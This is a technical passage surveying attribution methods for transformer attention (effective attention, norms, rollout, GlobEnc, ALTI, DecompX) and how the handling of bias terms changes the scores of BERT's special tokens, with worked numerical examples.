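Sun and Marasović (2021) followed it up in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*. They fine-tuned BERT on five tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and replaced ordinary with effective attention at test time. A neural network then sorted attention maps by their visual pattern. Vertical stripes, which mostly indicate that many positions attend to a special token, became rarer:

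| Task | Ordinary attention: maps with vertical stripes (%) | Effective attention (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RTE (entailment) | 27.9 | 11.5 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 31.8 | 13.0 |
| QNLI (question answering) | 27.9 | 5.1 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 17.6 | 14.6 |
| STS-B (similarity) | 35.5 | 13.6 |

In the final layer, [SEP] stopped dominating on every task where it had been prominent except SST-2, the only one of the five tasks with single-sentence inputs. Attention to [CLS] hardly changed on any task. The calculation roughly doubled the running time.

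Text length makes these results harder to interpret. Brunner and colleagues report that MRPC inputs average 58 tokens, so the two kinds of attention should be the same for many of them. Yet the stripes on MRPC fell by more than half. Sun and Marasović define the null space by the maximum input length, which they set to 128. If they padded shorter texts to that length, the padding would have enlarged the null space and caused part of the drop for [SEP].

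The result for [CLS] contradicts both the example from layer 4 and the norms. Fine-tuning could explain this, because a fine-tuned classifier uses [CLS] to make its prediction and the earlier studies used pre-trained BERT. The methods could also give different results for the same vector. If the [CLS] vector is short but points in a direction few others share, the projection still leaves much of its weight in place, even though its norm is small. For a sentence classifier, the norm is the more useful correction, since it works for inputs of any length and reduces a weight by degrees.

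### Direction, bias and depth

A norm ignores direction. Suppose three tokens contribute the vectors (2, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, 0.5). Their norms are 2, 2 and 0.5, but the first two cancel and the head outputs only the third. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore measure how far each contribution points along the output $o_i$:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\langle o_i,\ \alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\rangle}{\|o_i\|^2} = \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\|f(x_j)\|}{\|o_i\|}\,\cos(o_i, f(x_j))$$

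These scores add up to 1, and a negative score means that the token opposes the output. In the example, the scores are 0, 0 and 1. The scores can also understate a token's effect. Deleting only the first token would change the output from (0, 0.5) to (−2, 0.5), a large shift equal in size to the token's norm of 2, even though its score is 0.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token receives 0.708 of the attention on average. Weighting by vector length reduces this to 0.159, and including direction reduces it further to 0.142. Length appears to account for nearly all of the reduction in this model, but in the 1-billion-parameter model, including direction raises the first token's score from 0.147 to 0.243. Even in the 8B model, attention weight times relative length explains only 16 per cent of the variation in the first token's contribution weights across individual cases.

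The direction of the sink's value vector is also a reason to doubt that the sink is a no-op. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the first token's value vector points slightly away from those of other tokens, with a cosine of about −0.2, and Mudarisov and colleagues report a similar opposition in their five models. The sink may therefore cancel some of the combined contribution of many small attention weights. For example, in a one-dimensional head where the sink's value is −0.2 and the average of the other tokens is 1, the output is zero when the sink has 83 per cent of the attention and −0.2 when it has 100 per cent. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank the first token's value vector towards zero in layers 2 to 30 of the 8B model, the model's predictions steadily got worse, so even a short value vector can evidently have an effect.

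Cunningham and Muça Cirone also compared the measures in four decoder models by deleting the highest-scored tokens (setting their value vectors to zero). Predictions worsened least when they selected tokens by attention weight, more when they used weighted norms, and most when they used contribution weights. They protected sinks from deletion in this comparison. Without that protection, deleting the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse immediately. The researchers conclude that attention weights wrongly rank sinks as the most critical tokens, but the collapse after deletion shows that the models depend on sinks.

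Another limit is that $f(x)$ includes the value bias $b_V$, so a token with 80 per cent of the attention gets credit for 80 per cent of the bias. The bias can also hide the token's own contribution, $xW_VW_O$. When that contribution is about as long as the bias part and points the opposite way, $f(x)$ is close to zero. A short vector for [SEP] therefore doesn't prove that [SEP] itself adds little, and removing $b_V$ could raise its score.

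Finally, the norm measures attention in a single layer. By the middle of BERT, the vector at "film" contains information from the rest of the sentence, so a long vector from that position doesn't necessarily show how much the word "film" contributes. The norm also leaves out the residual connection, which may outweigh everything the attention heads add.

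## How weight on special tokens accumulates across layers

### Attention rollout

A norm describes one layer, but a classifier reads BERT only after twelve. To trace attention back to the input, Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout. They average the attention weights of a layer's heads into one matrix $\bar A_l$. To account for the residual connection, they add the identity matrix $I$, in which every token attends only to itself. Halving both terms keeps each row's sum at 1:

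$$\hat A_l = 0.5\,\bar A_l + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat A_L\, \hat A_{L-1} \cdots \hat A_1$$

The entry $R_{ij}$ sums over every route from input token $j$ to position $i$ in the last layer, and each route contributes the product of the weights along it. For a classifier that reads [CLS], the scores are the [CLS] row of $R$. That row sums to 1, so a higher score for [SEP] lowers the total score of the other tokens by the same amount.

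Suppose that in every layer the words of a text give [SEP] 0.6 of their attention and share the other 0.4 among themselves, while [SEP] attends only to itself. A word's row then keeps 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 of its weight on words. The remaining 0.3 moves to [SEP] and never comes back:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.3 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{12} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.014 & 0.986 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

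After twelve layers, $0.7^{12}$, or about 1.4 per cent, of the weight remains on the words. [SEP] has the other 98.6 per cent, although it received at most 60 per cent of a word's attention in any layer. If [CLS] distributes its attention as the words do, its row looks the same.

*ASAP* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the same process in vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens. It interprets the matrix product as a random walk that at each layer either stays where it is or moves according to the attention weights. Once a sink has emerged, it accumulates more and more of the walk's probability. The rows of the product also become more alike with depth, so the method stops multiplying at the layer where the sink appears. After enough steps, the walk's position barely depends on where it started, which would help explain why rollout maps of different sentences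 can be so hard to tell apart.

Rollout with fixed halves is still in use. *ASAP* builds on it, and *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies it to a vision transformer that classifies from [CLS]. The latter also points out that rollout gives the same scores whichever class one wants to explain.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The example overstates the usual loss because it assumes that attention to [SEP] is the same in every layer, that [SEP] passes no weight back to the words, and that attention and the residual connection contribute equally.

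The last assumption is part of rollout itself, and Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, tested it. They extended their vector norms to the whole attention block, meaning attention, the residual connection and the first layer normalisation. For each position, they compared the length of what comes from other tokens with the length of what comes from the position's own vector:

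$$r_i = \frac{\|\tilde x_{i \leftarrow \text{context}}\|}{\|\tilde x_{i \leftarrow \text{context}}\| + \|\tilde x_{i \leftarrow i}\|}$$

On Wikipedia text, this mixing ratio averaged 18.8 per cent in BERT-base, while rollout's fixed half-and-half split implies 48.6 per cent. The ratio varied from 1.3 to 61.3 per cent between tokens and layers, so no single constant would be right for all of them. The average is low partly because attention shrinks the vectors it passes on, and shrinks them further by giving large weights to short vectors. Heavy attention to [SEP] therefore reduces attention's real contribution, but rollout still counts that contribution as half.

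If a share $a$ of the words' attention goes to [SEP], attention makes up a fraction $\lambda$ of each layer, and [SEP] returns no weight to the words, then the words keep $(1-\lambda a)^L$ of the weight after $L$ layers. The table shows the effect of changing the example's assumptions one at a time, and then the last two together.

| Change to the example | Weight left on words after 12 layers (%) |
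|---|---|
| None ($a = 0.6$, $\lambda = 0.5$) | 1.4 |
| [SEP] gives a tenth of its attention to words | 15 |
| Only five layers attend to [SEP] | 17 |
| Attention counts for 0.19 of each layer | 23 |
| Vector length reduces the share of [SEP] to 0.1 | 54 |
| Attention counts for 0.19, and the share of [SEP] is 0.1 | 79 |

Two of these changes, the tenth that [SEP] gives back and the five layers, roughly match Clark and colleagues' measurements of BERT, where [SEP] drew more than half of all attention in layers 6 to 10 and gave less than a tenth of its own to other tokens. The small share that [SEP] gives back has a large effect because it also compounds across layers. If [SEP] gives a tenth of its attention back to the words, it can never take more than about 86 per cent of the weight, however deep the model is. The share of 0.1 is invented, but it shows that a modest excess in each layer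 can become a large one by the end.

Abnar and Zuidema also proposed a second method, attention flow, which treats the attention weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the largest flow from the top of the network to each input token. The narrowest pipe on a route limits its flow, so the route doesn't lose weight at every step. If we treat the words in the example as a single node, attention flow gives them 0.7 and [SEP] 1.0, so the words' weight no longer vanishes. The method is much slower than rollout because its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, compared with the square for rollout.

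Abnar and Zuidema first tested rollout on a six-layer model they trained to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced input tokens one at a time with an "unknown" token and recorded how the prediction changed. The rank correlation with these changes was 0.71 for rollout scores and 0.29 for the last layer's attention weights. On a small BERT variant fine-tuned on SST-2, rollout's correlation with gradients was only 0.13. They warned that rollout rests on many simplifying assumptions.

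### How [CLS] credits itself

[CLS] can gain weight without being a sink. The residual connection carries its vector from layer to layer, so one of the routes in rollout runs from the [CLS] token to the classifier without leaving the [CLS] position.

With fixed halves, if [CLS] never attends to itself, it keeps only $0.5^{12}$ of the weight through this route, or about 0.02 per cent. If it gives itself 0.6 of its attention in every layer, it keeps $0.8^{12}$, or about 7 per cent. The measured mixing ratio gives a similar figure of $0.81^{12}$, or about 8 per cent. These last two figures are above the even share of 4 per cent for an average SST-2 sentence of 25 tokens. Modelling the residual connection more accurately therefore reduces the score of [SEP] but can raise the score of [CLS].

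This calculation uses the average ratio for all tokens, and the ratio for [CLS] may differ. *GlobEnc* measures the residual connection for each token and layer. In its maps for "a deep and meaningful film." and "big fat waste of time.", [CLS] attends mostly to itself in the first few layers, and the weight moves to "meaningful" and "waste" only in deeper ones.

The credit [CLS] receives for its own vector accurately reflects where part of that vector came from. But [CLS] starts with the same vector in every text, so the part carried forward only by the residual connection can't be used to distinguish a good review from a bad one. At most, it can favour one class by a similar amount each time.

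[CLS] can also get a high score when the prediction isn't read from its position. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) fine-tuned BERT to choose between two words at a masked position, so the prediction came from the [MASK] vector and [CLS] had no part in the training objective. In one example, a choice between "were" and "is", attention-based scores still focused on [CLS], even though replacing the subject, "pictures", with an unknown token destroyed the model's confidence in the right answer. The residual route leads back to [MASK] in this case, so it can't explain the score. [CLS] gained its weight by attracting attention from other positions, as [SEP] does in the compounding example.

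### GlobEnc

Modarressi and colleagues tested whether rollout fails because its matrices are inaccurate. Their method, GlobEnc, keeps rollout's matrix multiplication but replaces each layer's attention weights with vector lengths. GlobEnc takes the vector that token $j$ contributes to position $i$ through all the heads, and adds the residual vector $x_i$ when $i$ and $j$ are the same. It then applies the scaling of both layer normalisations and measures the length of the result. It leaves out the feed-forward network because that network is non-linear, although the network's output still affects the standard deviation by which the second normalisation divides.

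They added these parts one at a time to a fine-tuned BERT-base and compared the [CLS] row with gradient saliency, the length of the gradient multiplied by the input vector. The table gives the average rank correlation on film reviews (SST-2), sentence pairs (MNLI) and hate speech (HateXplain).

| Content of each layer's matrix | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
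| Weights, fixed residual (standard rollout) | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Weights, measured residual | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Norms | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Norms, fixed residual | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Norms, true residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Norms, true residual, first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| Norms, true residual, both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

The third row keeps the attention weights between different tokens in their original proportions and uses the ratios from GlobEnc to correct only how much each position mixes in. On SST-2, this raises the correlation from −0.24 to 0.19, so a good part of standard rollout's error comes from the fixed halves. Using norms raises the correlation more, and combining the two corrections raises it most. BERT-large shows the same pattern on SST-2, with −0.25 for standard rollout and 0.83 for GlobEnc. In ELECTRA,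 a related model with a different training task, the figures are −0.37 and 0.64.

Multiplying the matrices from successive layers can improve attributions, but it also amplifies any errors in the matrices. With GlobEnc's vector norms, the last layer alone correlates with saliency at 0.41, and multiplying the matrices from all twelve layers raises the correlation to 0.77.

### Opposed outlier weights in layer normalisation

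The drop from 0.73 to −0.21 is odd, since the first normalisation is part of the model and including it ought to help. Layer normalisation can change the order of the tokens' contributions at a position when it subtracts the mean or multiplies each dimension by its learned factor $\gamma$, but not when it divides them all by the same standard deviation.

A few of these factors are extreme. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) looked for dimensions where, in at least half of the layers, the factor and bias of the layer's final normalisation both lie at least three standard deviations from the mean. BERT-base has two such dimensions out of 768. Setting their factors and biases to zero, 48 numbers in all, raised the model's loss on masked words from 2.30 to 4.53, while zeroing randomly chosen dimensions raised it only to 2.31. In a model fine-tuned on SST-2, zeroing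 the two extreme dimensions lowered accuracy by 20.8 points.

Modarressi and colleagues compared the outlier factors of the two normalisations within each layer and found strong negative correlations, meaning that one tends to shrink the dimensions the other stretches. A two-dimensional example shows how this could affect a score. If [SEP] contributes the vector (0.1, 0.3) and "meaningful" contributes (1, 0.1), their lengths are about 0.3 and 1.0. If the first normalisation multiplies the second dimension by 10, the lengths become 3.0 and 1.4, and [SEP] now has the longer vector. If the second normalisation then multiplies that dimension by 0.1, the lengths return to their original values.

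In BERT the cancellation is only partial, and Modarressi and colleagues present it as speculation. But they found that the problem already exists within single layers. On 256 SST-2 sentences, a layer's lengths matched a gradient-based map of the same layer much less closely when they included only the first normalisation. Multiplication across layers therefore doesn't cause the drop, though it may make it worse.

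### What the correlations measure

Gradient saliency is itself an attribution method, so a correlation of 0.77 shows that GlobEnc agrees with it but not that either method is faithful. The result also depends on the set-up. Standard rollout scored 0.13 on SST-2 in Abnar and Zuidema's experiments but −0.24 in those of Modarressi and colleagues, who used a larger model and multiplied the gradients by the input.

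*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* compared attribution scores with the effects of an intervention instead. It replaced tokens one at a time in sentences that test grammatical agreement and measured how much the probability of the right word fell. GlobEnc's scores had a correlation with these falls of −0.01 in pre-trained BERT and −0.09 after fine-tuning. The paper's own method, Value Zeroing, did best, with correlations of 0.26 and 0.31. It sets a token's value vector to zero in each layer, measures how much the layer's output changes direction, and combines the layers by rollout. Gradient-based scores did worse than Value Zeroing, so they are a doubtful standard for this task too. GlobEnc's high correlations elsewhere therefore can't replace a test by intervention. The comparison doesn't refute the results on SST-2, though, because the task was different and the prediction came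 from [MASK] rather than [CLS].

Modarressi and colleagues describe correlating the whole [CLS] row with the saliency scores and mention no step that removes [CLS] or [SEP], so the correlations appear to include both tokens. In a short text, these two tokens can determine the result. For example, "a deep and meaningful film." has eight tokens, counting [CLS] and [SEP]. If two methods rank the six ordinary tokens identically, but one puts the special tokens first and the other puts them last, the rank correlation is −0.14, close to the −0.11 for raw attention on SST-2.

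For a sentence of 25 tokens, the same disagreement would still leave a correlation of 0.56, so the negative averages on SST-2 probably also reflect misranked ordinary tokens, perhaps punctuation and common words. Computing the correlation for words alone would show how much of GlobEnc's improvement comes from moving [CLS] and [SEP] down the ranking.

### ALTI

*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) introduced a different replacement for attention weights, called ALTI. It also splits the output of the attention block, $y_i$, into one vector $T_i(x_j)$ for each token. Instead of asking how long each vector is, it asks how close the vector comes to the whole output:

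$$d_{ij} = \|y_i - T_i(x_j)\|_1, \qquad c_{ij} = \frac{\max(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - d_{ij})}{\sum_k \max(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - d_{ik})}$$

The subscript 1 stands for the Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences across all dimensions. A token whose vector is close to zero is about as far from the output as zero is, so its score is close to zero. This is the desired result for an idle head that attends to [SEP].

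One reason for the change is that the vectors in this decomposition point in more varied directions, so a long one may have little to do with the result. Length would be a good measure if they all pointed roughly the same way, because a longer vector would then always add more to the output. With the earlier vectors (2, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, 0.5), which sum to (0, 0.5), ALTI scores the first two tokens zero and gives all the weight to the third. It doesn't give negative scores, so a token that opposes the output gets the same zero score as one that does nothing.

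The other reason is the outlier dimensions. Ordinary length squares each entry, so one large entry can dominate it. In a vector with one entry of 10 and 767 entries of 0.1, the large entry makes up 93 per cent of the squared length but only 12 per cent of the Manhattan length. As a result, ALTI seems much less sensitive to the opposed normalisations. It includes the first normalisation without the collapse seen in GlobEnc's lengths, and adding the second made a negligible difference on SST-2 across ten BERT models trained from different random seeds. The damage in the GlobEnc experiment therefore probably came as much from measuring stretched vectors by their ordinary length as from leaving a component out.

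In Modarressi and colleagues' masking test, ALTI scored an AOPC of 0.416 on SST-2, compared with 0.307 for GlobEnc and 0.310 for the gradient multiplied by the input. ALTI also beat GlobEnc on the other three datasets, though only narrowly on two. Because the test masks only ordinary tokens, it shows that ALTI ranks words better but doesn't test whether its scores for [CLS] and [SEP] are right.

ALTI still gives [CLS] credit through the residual connection, because a position's own vector is usually the largest part of its output and so tends to lie close to that output. Like GlobEnc, it also reduces each vector to a single number before multiplying the layers. Credit that [SEP] gains in layer 7, for example, therefore still reaches the top layer even if no later layer uses the direction of its vector. DecompX avoids this loss of information by carrying whole vectors up to the classifier.

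## How the handling of bias terms changes a special token's score

The vectors that DecompX carries up to the classifier, one for each input token, don't add up to the model's output on their own, because the layers also add bias terms, which come from no token. For the score of a class $c$, the full sum is

$$y_c = \sum_k y_{c \leftarrow k} + r_c$$

where $y_{c \leftarrow k}$ is the contribution of token $k$ and $r_c$ is the contribution of all the biases together. A method can discard $r_c$, report it as a separate item or divide it among the tokens. If the token scores have to add up to the model's score, it must divide $r_c$, and the result depends on the rule. [SEP] can look like the most important token in a text under one rule and a minor one under another.

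Although the biases are constants, $r_c$ depends on the text, because the text determines how later layers change them. These layers divide a bias by the standard deviation of the vector it was added to, carry it from one position to another through attention, and may pass it on or block it in their feed-forward networks. Every token may therefore have affected the size of $r_c$, even though no token supplied it.

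### Five conventions

The choices are easiest to see in a single attention head. Let $u_j = x_j W_V W_O$ be the part of token $j$'s transformed vector that depends on $x_j$, and $b = b_V W_O$ the value bias after the output projection. The attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ sum to 1 over $j$, so the head's output is $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} u_j + b$.

| Convention | Vector credited to token $j$ | What happens to the rest of $b$ |
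|---|---|---|
| Value bias stays with the attended token | $\alpha_{ij}(u_j + b)$ | Nothing is left |
| NoBias | $\alpha_{ij} u_j$ | Discarded |
| Separate component | $\alpha_{ij} u_j$ | Reported as its own item |
| Equal split among $n$ tokens | $\alpha_{ij} u_j + b/n$ | Nothing is left |
| AbsDot | $\alpha_{ij} u_j + \omega_j b$ | Nothing is left |

Kobayashi and colleagues used the first convention in their 2021 analysis of the attention block, as they had in their earlier work on norms. They kept the value bias inside each token's vector and left out the output bias and the normalisation bias $\beta$. They ignored $\beta$ because it is not part of what a position receives from other tokens or what it keeps of its own vector. That is a good reason when the aim is to compare those two quantities within one layer.

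GlobEnc follows the same convention but combines the layers by rollout, so biases omitted in one layer are counted in later ones. Each layer's calculation starts from the model's actual vector $x_j$, which contains every bias added so far, and credits all of it to position $j$. A bias that GlobEnc omits in layer 3 is therefore part of each position's own vector in layer 4. When a method instead carries separate vectors through the model, a bias dropped under NoBias in layer 3 stays out of all later layers.

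Splitting the bias equally among tokens is the simplest way to make the scores add up, but each token's share then depends on how many tokens the text contains. Padding, the filler that brings short texts up to a fixed length, also gets the same share as a word.

### Biases as a separate component

Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, carry one extra vector through a decoder model for the biases. At every position it starts at zero. Layer normalisation and attention then treat it like the tokens' vectors, and each new bias is added to it along the way. At the top of the model, the scores for the next word are

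$$\mathbf{z}_i = \sum_{k=1}^{i} \mathbf{z}'_{i,k} + \mathbf{b}_i$$

with one term for each input token and one for the biases.

Oh and Schuler measure a token's importance by subtracting its term $\mathbf{z}'_{i,k}$ from the model's scores while leaving the bias term in place. They then convert the remaining scores to probabilities and record how far the log probability of the next word falls. In a version of the OPT language model with about 125 million parameters, this measure correlated only weakly with attention weights and gradient norms.

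The activation function $\sigma$ of the feed-forward network also contributes to the bias in this method. Oh and Schuler replace the curve with its tangent at the value the model computed. The tangent usually has a nonzero intercept, which they add to the bias vector. For GELU, BERT's activation function, an input of 1 gives an output of 0.84, and the tangent there has a slope of 1.08 and an intercept of −0.24. Even a model with no learned biases would therefore have a nonzero bias component.

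Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, also give the biases their own term, but they divide the rest by component rather than by token. They write BERT's vector at each position as the sum of four terms, for the input, the attention heads, the feed-forward networks and the biases. The bias term includes the means that layer normalisation subtracts as well as learned constants. It excludes the first bias of each feed-forward network, which stays in the feed-forward term because it is added before the non-linear function.

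Treating the bias as a separate component describes the model most literally, but [SEP]'s score is still misleading. In the attention head above, the tokens get exactly the same vectors as under NoBias. The only difference is that the reader can see how much the tokens don't explain.

### A bias component that doesn't depend on the tokens

*Local Interpretation of Transformer Based on Linear Decomposition* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) starts with a separate bias component and then redistributes part of it. The paper interprets this component as the model's guess before it sees any input, such as the chance that a sentence begins with "The". That guess shouldn't change with the input, but in a plain decomposition the component does.

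A neuron with the ReLU activation passes on positive values and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose two tokens contribute 4 and −1 to its input and the biases contribute −1, so the neuron receives 2 and outputs 2. The plain decomposition assigns 4 and −1 to the tokens and −1 to the biases. If the tokens had contributed only 0.5 in total, the neuron would have received −0.5 and output zero. The bias component would then have been zero as well, so whether the biases contribute to the output depends on the tokens.

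Yang and colleagues therefore define the bias component after ReLU as the output the biases would have produced alone, which here is $\mathrm{relu}(-1) = 0$. They propose two ways to divide the missing −1 among the tokens. With absolute shares, they divide the absolute value of each token's contribution by the sum of the absolute values. The shares are 0.8 and 0.2, giving the tokens scores of 3.2 and −1.2. With signed shares, they divide each contribution by the sum of the contributions, with signs kept. The shares are 4/3 and −1/3, giving scores of 2.67 and −0.67. Both pairs of scores sum to the correct output of 2.

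The method thus combines two conventions, keeping a separate component for the biases and dividing only the part that depended on the input. Yang and colleagues tested it on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, after replacing GELU with ReLU during fine-tuning. Deleting the 20 per cent of tokens with the highest scores lowered the probability of the predicted class by 57.7 percentage points on SST-2, compared with 48.9 for the plain decomposition. On IMDB, which has longer film reviews, the figures were 87.1 and 81.6. On translation, where they deleted four tokens at a time, the figures were 68.0 and 67.0. So the handling of biases can change which words score highest, at least in the sentiment tasks.

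### DecompX step by step

DecompX has no separate bias component. Modarressi and colleagues write the vector at position $i$ in layer $\ell$ as a sum over the input tokens,

$$x_i^\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{N} x_{i \Leftarrow k}^\ell$$

and work out how each component of the layer changes the parts $x_{i \Leftarrow k}^\ell$.

**Attention.** The part of the attention output that comes from input token $k$ is

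$$z_{i \Leftarrow k}^\ell = \sum_h \sum_j \alpha_{ij}^h\, x_{j \Leftarrow k}^\ell\, W_V^h W_O^h$$

If an early layer adds information from "meaningful" to the vector for "film", and [CLS] attends to "film" in a later layer, that contribution is still attributed to "meaningful". Subsequent layers can then amplify the contribution or leave it unused.

The attention bias $b_{Att}$ is left over, and AbsDot divides it. Each token's share is

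$$\omega_k = \frac{|b_{Att} \cdot z_{i \Leftarrow k}^\ell|}{\sum_{m} |b_{Att} \cdot z_{i \Leftarrow m}^\ell|}$$

so a token gets a large share if its vector is long and lies close to the line along which the bias points, in either direction.

At the residual connection, DecompX only has to add the two sets of parts. For layer normalisation, it subtracts each part's own mean from that part and divides the result by the standard deviation of the whole vector, as GlobEnc does. AbsDot then splits the bias $\beta$ in the same way as the attention bias, with shares based on the parts it is added to.

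**Feed-forward network.** DecompX replaces the activation function with a straight line through the origin and the point given by the function's actual input and output. In each dimension, the slope is the output divided by the input, and DecompX multiplies every token's part by it. Suppose two tokens contribute 3 and −2 to the input of a GELU neuron. The neuron receives 1 and outputs 0.84, so the tokens get 2.52 and −1.68. With Oh and Schuler's tangent, they would get 3.25 and −2.17, and the biases would get −0.24. The line through the origin leaves no remainder, but it requires a function that is zero at zero. Modarressi and colleagues also assume that the function always increases. GELU decreases for some negative inputs, but they ignore this because its values there are small.

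**Classification head.** The same rules apply as the parts of the final [CLS] vector pass through the pooler and the classifier. Each token gets one number per class, and the numbers for a class add up to the model's score for that class. A token can therefore count for one class and against another, whereas GlobEnc and ALTI give it a single positive score.

In BERT-base, AbsDot has to divide 62 biases, five in each of the twelve encoder layers and two in the classification head. It divides those in the encoder layers separately at every position.

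DecompX, Oh and Schuler's method, and the method of Yang and colleagues all treat the attention weights and standard deviations as fixed. Yang and colleagues tested this assumption by measuring the gradients that reached the input through these quantities. On SST-2, those gradients had an average length of 0.0006, compared with 10.35 for gradients through other routes. In translation, the relative gap was smaller, at 2.26 and 15.05. The assumption seems reasonable for small changes to a classifier's input. But a special token may matter mainly because it takes attention away from other tokens, and a decomposition with fixed weights can't show that.

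### The bias ablation

Modarressi and colleagues removed parts of DecompX one at a time and repeated the masking test on four datasets. The table gives the AOPC, averaged over masking rates.

| Version | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |
| Without biases (NoBias) | 0.635 | 0.705 | 0.437 | 0.615 |
| Without feed-forward networks | 0.494 | 0.601 | 0.452 | 0.546 |
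| Without classification head | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |

Leaving out the biases makes very little difference. The scores are slightly better without them on three of the four datasets, and including them helps only on QNLI. This measure therefore gives no reason to use AbsDot. However, as in the comparison with ALTI, the test never masks [CLS] or [SEP].

Modarressi and colleagues argue for including biases on grounds of interpretation. They show the scores for a sentence pair from MNLI, where the model must judge whether one sentence follows from the other. They observe that special tokens such as [SEP] are "weighed disproportionately" without the biases, and that including the biases corrects this.

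This is one example, and the judgement that the weight was disproportionate assumes that special tokens have less influence. The paper describes them as "presumably less influential" but reports no intervention on [SEP] to confirm it. The lower score is more plausible to a human reader, but it may or may not be more faithful to the model.

They also say that the order of importance in this example is the same with and without biases. This is compatible with a correction to [SEP] if the order refers to signed scores.

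### The zero point

Suppose the model gives "entailment" a score of 2. The biases contribute 3, [SEP] contributes −3 and a word contributes 2. Under NoBias, the two token scores add up to −1, although the model's score is positive. [SEP] also has the largest absolute score and would get the darkest shade of red.

When scores are single numbers and the bias $r$ is positive, AbsDot multiplies every positive score by $1 + r/S$ and every negative one by $1 - r/S$, where $S$ is the sum of the absolute scores. With $r = 3$ and $S = 5$, [SEP] goes from −3 to −1.2 and the word from 2 to 3.2, so the scores now add up to 2, as they should. The word still ranks above [SEP], but [SEP] no longer has the larger absolute score. Splitting the bias equally would give −1.5 for [SEP] and 3.5 for the word.

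If the bias is larger than $S$, the negative scores become positive. In the real model, AbsDot also compares whole vectors in the earlier layers, so a token's sign can change under other conditions too. A token can therefore turn from red to green only because the method handles the biases differently, even though the model is the same. Modarressi and colleagues say that adding the biases "fixes the origin", meaning that the sign of a score then shows whether the token counts for or against the class.

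Mickus and colleagues had pre-trained BERT predict masked words from different combinations of their four terms, which gives some idea of how much a model can depend on this offset. BERT's own output layer was right 57.3 per cent of the time with all four terms, but only 32.5 per cent without the bias term. When they trained a new output layer for each combination, accuracy averaged 55.7 per cent with all four terms and 55.5 per cent without the bias term. The biases appear to contain almost no information about the missing word that the other terms lack, but the original output layer depends on them. An explanation that omits them therefore describes a sum the model never used to make a prediction.

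Even so, a score of zero for one class doesn't mean the prediction is neutral. Softmax turns the class scores into probabilities, which don't change if every score rises by the same amount. Adding 5 to all the classifier's final biases would therefore leave every prediction unchanged, but AbsDot would divide the extra 5 among the tokens, and many red tokens could turn green. The difference between two class scores avoids this problem because the added constant cancels, so its zero is more meaningful for a question such as "why positive and not negative?"

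### Why [SEP] may grow when the biases go

The value bias may explain the large weight on [SEP]. The argument below is based only on the formulas, and no one has measured the effect in BERT.

The short vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues found for [SEP] include the value bias $b$, so each is the sum $u_{\mathrm{[SEP]}} + b$. If $u_{\mathrm{[SEP]}}$ and $b$ are long but nearly cancel, a method that drops $b$ measures the full length of $u_{\mathrm{[SEP]}}$.

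An idle head makes such a cancellation likely wherever the value bias is large. The head adds $b$ to its output however it distributes its attention. If it gives nearly all its weight to [SEP] and its output is close to zero, then $u_{\mathrm{[SEP]}}$ has to be close to $-b$. More generally, dropping the bias lengthens a token's vector when

$$u_j \cdot b < -\tfrac{1}{2}\|b\|^2$$

that is, when the token's own part points far enough against the bias.

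Consider a head that attends to [SEP] and one word. The mapped bias is (1, 0). [SEP] has a weight of 0.8 and a bias-free vector of (−0.9, 0), and the word has a weight of 0.2 and a bias-free vector of (0.5, 1). There is no output bias. With its bias, the [SEP] vector is only (0.1, 0), as one would expect of an idle head. The head's output is

$$0.8\,(-0.9, 0) + 0.2\,(0.5, 1) + (1, 0) = (0.38, 0.2)$$

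The conventions divide it as follows.

| Convention | [SEP] | Word | Share of [SEP] in the summed norms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value bias stays with the token | (0.08, 0) | (0.30, 0.20) | 18 |
| Equal split | (−0.22, 0) | (0.60, 0.20) | 26 |
| AbsDot | (0.16, 0) | (0.22, 0.20) | 35 |
| NoBias | (−0.72, 0) | (0.10, 0.20) | 76 |

When the bias is a separate component, the two tokens have the same vectors as under NoBias. [SEP] then makes up 37 per cent of the total if the bias counts as a third item, and still 76 per cent if the total includes only the tokens.

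The handling of the bias can also change the sign of [SEP]'s score. If the classifier used only the first dimension, [SEP] would count against the class under NoBias and an equal split, but for it under the other two conventions. If the classifier used only the second dimension, the scores would be 0 and 0.2 in every row. The handling of the bias therefore affects the scores only to the extent that later layers use the direction of the bias.

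Under NoBias, the norm of [SEP] in an idle head is roughly its attention weight times the length of the mapped bias, so more attention again means a higher score. Removing the bias undoes the correction that vector norms had made, which depended on the attention weight multiplying a short vector.

### Evidence from BERT

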